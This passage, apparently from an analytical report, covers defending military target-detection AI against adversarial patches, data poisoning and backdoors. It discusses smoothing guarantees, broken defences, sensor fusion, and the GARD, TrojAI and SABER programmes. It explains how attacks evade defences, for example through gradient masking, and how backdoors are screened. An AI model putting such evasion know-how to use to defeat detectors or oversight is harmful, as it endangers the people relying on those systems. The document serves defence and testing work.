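### A guarantee with a short reach

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, because an attack stronger than the one used in training may still succeed. Randomised smoothing offers a limited mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If that label has a clear majority, a small change to the original image cannot alter the result.

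The guarantee covers every change smaller than a radius R:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

σ is the strength of the noise, pA the share of noisy copies that get the winning label and pB the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which an attacker who moves the image by a distance d lowers the winner's figure by d/σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The two figures are equal when d equals R, so the label cannot change at any smaller distance. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is about 0.64.

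The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. A roof patch that changes 500 pixels by 0.5 each moves the image by √(500 × 0.25), or about 11.2, which is more than 17 times the radius. The guarantee would cover a change of 0.5 to one pixel, but not the same change to two pixels. It also would not cover the faint attack on the simple detector, because changing 10,000 pixels by 0.03 each moves the image by 3.

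Stronger noise would extend the radius, but reaching 11.2 with the same vote shares would require a σ of about 8.7. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so noise that strong would hide the launcher. The method is also slow. With 1,000 noisy copies of each frame, a drone filming at 30 frames per second would have to run its model 30,000 times a second. Vassilev and colleagues add that smoothing typically gives a guarantee for only some test images.

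Researchers have developed other guarantees specifically for patches. Some methods cover each part of the image in turn and check whether the answer stays the same. These methods require an assumed maximum patch size, and they work less easily when a patch fills the launcher's roof, because covering the patch also covers much of the launcher.

Formal verification treats the model as a set of equations and proves that no change to the input within a given limit can alter its answer. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it scales poorly, requires a lot of computation and works only with certain mathematical operations. Like smoothing, it also requires someone to define the permitted changes in advance, and nobody has equations that cover every way to disguise a launcher.

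### Defences that failed under a better attack

Researchers have proposed many other defences, but later work has broken many of them. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences. They also cite work showing that detecting an adversarial example is as hard as classifying it correctly, which is discouraging for an army that hopes to filter out attacks before they reach the model.

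A common reason for such failures is gradient masking. The defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the weakness, so tests that rely on the gradient miss it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), researchers plotted how the loss changed around an image and found a surface full of spikes, on which an ordinary gradient attack would soon get stuck. The surface became much smoother when they switched off the defence's random processing. They concluded that two existing tests would have given strong evidence that the defence's original evaluation was untrustworthy.

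A good test therefore uses an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defence. This takes time and skill, and different adaptive attacks are hard to compare. RobustBench, whose leaderboard Bunzel used, tests every model with the same attack, AutoAttack, and invites outsiders to submit stronger ones. It was set up because it was still unclear which defences worked, despite more than 3,000 papers on the subject. An army that buys a "robust" detector should ask who attacked it in testing and whether they knew how the defence worked.

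Published attacks can be exaggerated too. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many attacks from the literature but not others, and suspected that the original researchers had picked their best examples.

Tests also need to include crude attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that sent 4,600 uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any calculation. Training a model to resist faint calculated changes might not help it against such tricks.

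### Changing the image before the model reads it

Attacks are often more fragile than the models they target, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that an army could exploit this by shrinking or enlarging each image and running separate detectors on the different versions. They think a patch is extremely unlikely to work at every scale, and that disagreement between the detectors could at least alert an analyst.

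Resizing images and adding detectors are sensible precautions, but they may be less reliable than their proponents expect. Attackers can average over many image sizes when they calculate an adversarial pattern, as the makers of early patches did. Shrinking the image blurs the pattern, but it also blurs the details that distinguish a launcher from a lorry. Each extra detector also uses power that a small drone may not have.

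Another defence scrambles the pixels in a secret way, both when the model is trained and when it is used. In tests, this made the attacks much less effective but cut the model's accuracy by 20%, because image models rely on neighbouring pixels to recognise shapes. A captured drone would also have the secret scrambling on board, so the enemy might recover it along with the weights.

Defending models that process intercepted speech takes fewer resources. To counter RAND's "slow" attack, an army could reduce all recordings to the lowest sampling rate it expects and train one model on them.

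### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion, which combines readings from several kinds of sensor into one judgement, is one of the most promising defences against printed patterns. Its value depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree.

Suppose an army looks for launchers with a camera, a radar and an infrared sensor. Each sensor misses 10% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers, and the sensors' errors are independent. The table compares two rules in an area with 20,000 harmless vehicles.

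| Rule | Launchers missed without an attack | Launchers missed when a pattern defeats the camera | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three sensors must agree | 2.8% | 19% | 6 |
| One sensor is enough | 0.1% | 1% | 594 |

Under majority voting, the defeated camera still counts, and it always reports "no launcher". Both of the other sensors have to find the launcher, so the system misses more launchers than a single working sensor would. If one sensor is enough to raise an alarm, the pattern has little effect, but the analysts receive about a hundred times as many false alarms, and a decoy has to fool only one sensor. An army has to know whether the enemy is more likely to hide launchers or set out decoys to choose the best rule.

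Errors in different sensors may not be independent. A net, a barn or heavy rain can impair several sensors at once, and a patch designed for both visible light and infrared might do the same.

### The Uber crash

Zhang and colleagues examined a fatal accident that involved no attacker to show how sensor fusion can fail. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with an automated driving system struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

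According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, on which Zhang and colleagues relied, the software changed its classification of the woman at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. When it classified her as "other", it treated her as stationary. The camera detected her only two seconds before the impact, although the road was adequately lit. By the time the software identified her correctly, it had too few past positions to predict that she would cross the car's path.

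The car seems to have relied on whichever sensor had a detection at that moment; it did not take a vote among them. Zhang and colleagues infer that a vote would have failed too, because two of the three sensors did not detect the woman correctly. Something unusual for one sensor, such as a person pushing a bicycle outside a crossing, can be unusual for the others as well.

One recommended defence is software that keeps a running record of every object around it. When a sensor detects something, the software first tries to match it to an object already in the record, whatever label the sensor has given it. After one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber changed its system to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the changed system would have prevented the collision.

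The same design would help against a pattern that makes a launcher look like a lorry in some frames and a launcher in others. In a system like Uber's, each change of label would erase the vehicle's track, so the pattern would not have to hide the launcher. A system with a running record would show one vehicle moving steadily along a road with an unstable label, which should prompt an analyst to look more closely.

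### Secrecy and speed

In RAND's small test, an attacker who knew the model did only modestly better than one who didn't, so secrecy is a weaker defence than it may seem. Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of secrecy against the protection it gives.

The speed of retraining may matter more, since an army can retrain its detector to resist a trick it knows about. Discovered decoys are especially useful for this because each one provides a new training picture of something that is not a launcher.

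RAND estimates that installing new software takes only hours, while retraining people takes weeks, so installation is the smallest part of the delay. Suppose the enemy repaints its launchers every 28 days. If the army takes 21 days to notice a new pattern, ten to retrain the detector and one to install it, the fix arrives four days after the enemy has changed the paint again. If the army notices in three days, the fix arrives after 14, and the detector works properly for half of each cycle. Faster installation would save at most a day in either case.

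Zhang and colleagues want people to watch continuously for patterns in the detector's failures. An army could also have analysts search a random sample of the frames in which the detector found nothing and count what it missed. The army would need enough analysts to do this during a war, when they are busiest.

A retrained model can also be worse than the old one. It may recognise launchers in the new paint but miss them in snow, and an army that skips testing to save time may not discover this until winter.

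### GARD and TrojAI

The US government paid for research on these problems well before AI-guided drones became common. DARPA's GARD programme, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, began around 2020. Its most lasting products were public testing tools, including Armory, a platform where researchers could run many attacks against many defences under the same conditions. In 2024, DARPA passed the results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. GARD made testing more consistent, but it did not produce a model that resists every attack.

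IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started TrojAI in 2019 to work on detecting backdoors. It gave teams large collections of trained models, and the teams had to identify which ones contained a backdoor, usually without seeing the training data. An army that downloads a pretrained model faces the same problem, and AutoDetect does not help in that situation.

Two approaches for detecting backdoors became common. In trigger inversion, software searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many different images. Such a pattern may indicate a backdoor, but it is not proof, because a calculated patch can also make a clean model fail. In weight analysis, researchers train a classifier on the weights of many clean and poisoned models to tell them apart. The classifier works best on models similar to those in its training set, and a model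 with an enemy's backdoor may resemble none of them. TrojAI therefore left armies with screening methods that are useful but can miss a backdoor.

### SABER

DARPA's current programme, described in *SABER*, is based on the premise that "the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems remain largely unknown." Its red team, a group that plays the enemy, will attack American systems that the military could deploy within one to three years.

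The red team may combine physical objects, calculated attacks, hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the AI fails as a result. For example, it could break into a data link to corrupt the images a model receives. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said that security work had been "overly focused on the model", at the expense of the sensors, data and communications around it.

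Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, describes two systems under test.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive itself across rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control |
| Sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar and a measure of vegetation | Optical camera, with an optional thermal camera |
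| Movement | On the ground, along fairly predictable paths | In three dimensions, with an approach from any direction |
| Main measure | Average speed | Share of missions completed |

The ground vehicle may come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving. A question in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) is worded as if it does, and DARPA does not correct this in its answer. DARPA has since finished RACER's own tests, the last of them at Fort Irwin in California.

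The red team will work with four levels of access: white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box. Grey-box means partial knowledge of the system. Hidden-box apparently means the team cannot even query it, which is the normal position of an enemy that has not captured a copy. Comparing the four levels outdoors could fill an important gap, since the field tests by RAND and by Woo and Lee both gave the attacker full knowledge. DARPA also plans to test poisoned training data and to vary how noticeable the attacks are.

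Bastian scores the red team with a formula:

R = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

This R is unrelated to the smoothing radius. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the three θ values are weights that add up to one. If an attack halves the vehicle's speed, P is 0.5. With T = 0.6, C = 0.4 and equal weights, R is 2.

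DARPA wants R to be 20% higher in the third experiment than in the first, and 40% higher in the fourth. But the team can raise R without doing more damage. If it prepares the same attack in half the time, T falls to 0.3 and R rises to 2.5, a gain of 25%. Counting preparation time is a reasonable way to measure a threat, since enemies also prefer attacks that are quicker to prepare. It does mean, though, that a higher R would not prove that the vehicle is easier to stop, so DARPA should publish the three parts of R separately.

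The DARPA programme may publish very little, because participants need the agency's approval before publishing and the exercises are open only to people with a security clearance. The programme is "not interested in defense", although the red team will tell the makers of the systems what it finds. It leaves out language models, so its results will not show how well the Maven Smart System's assistants resist prompt injection.

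By early December 2026, only contract awards from SABER had become public, and no results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported an award of $3.9 million to the defence company BAE Systems in February. The software company Kitware received $4 million to develop attacks that work in the physical world. The plan allows four months for preparation, nine for the ground vehicle, nine for the drone and two to finish. If this schedule began around the time of the BAE award, the drone exercise would run until late 2027.

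### Rules for testing

Bastian lists six phases in the established procedure for American cybersecurity testing, ending with an assessment in which testers act like a real enemy. His slides from March 2025 show only rudimentary versions of the first three phases for AI. According to the slides, the Pentagon also had no suitable testing ground for AI red teams and no proper guidelines for certifying them.

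The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as intended against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. An adversarial pattern is clearly such a countermeasure. But two years later, DARPA still described only a "limited ability" to assess how vulnerable deployed systems are to adversarial attacks. A programme office could follow the directive in good faith and still have no good way to find out how well its detector would withstand one.

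The directive also calls for new tests when a weapon's software changes, using automated tools where feasible. This guards against the retrained detector that fails in snow, but it slows the repairs that RAND considers so important. An army could reduce the delay by preparing a large set of test images in advance, including examples of every attack it has seen, and running each new model on all of them overnight.

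The directive covers weapons, so it does not clearly apply to software that recommends targets to people. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, passed in December 2025, is broader. It gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a department-wide AI security policy covering threats such as model tampering, prompt injection and model extraction. Because the act mainly calls for a policy, its effect depends on what the Pentagon requires of each programme and who checks compliance.

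In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to cut its staff from 94 to 46. SIGNAL Media names that office as one of SABER's partners, so it is likely to be among the bodies that use the programme's methods. The individual services have their own testers, but the central office exists because a service that wants a new weapon has a reason to test it leniently.

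Allied rules are mostly general. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for testing throughout a system's life, but they are political commitments. Britain's Ministry of Defence has had a binding directive on dependable AI for its own staff since 2024. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires most US allies to review whether a new weapon would break international law. It leaves the choice of tests to each country, although a reviewer can hardly judge whether a drone will distinguish a launcher from a milk tanker without knowing how it performs when someone tries to fool it.
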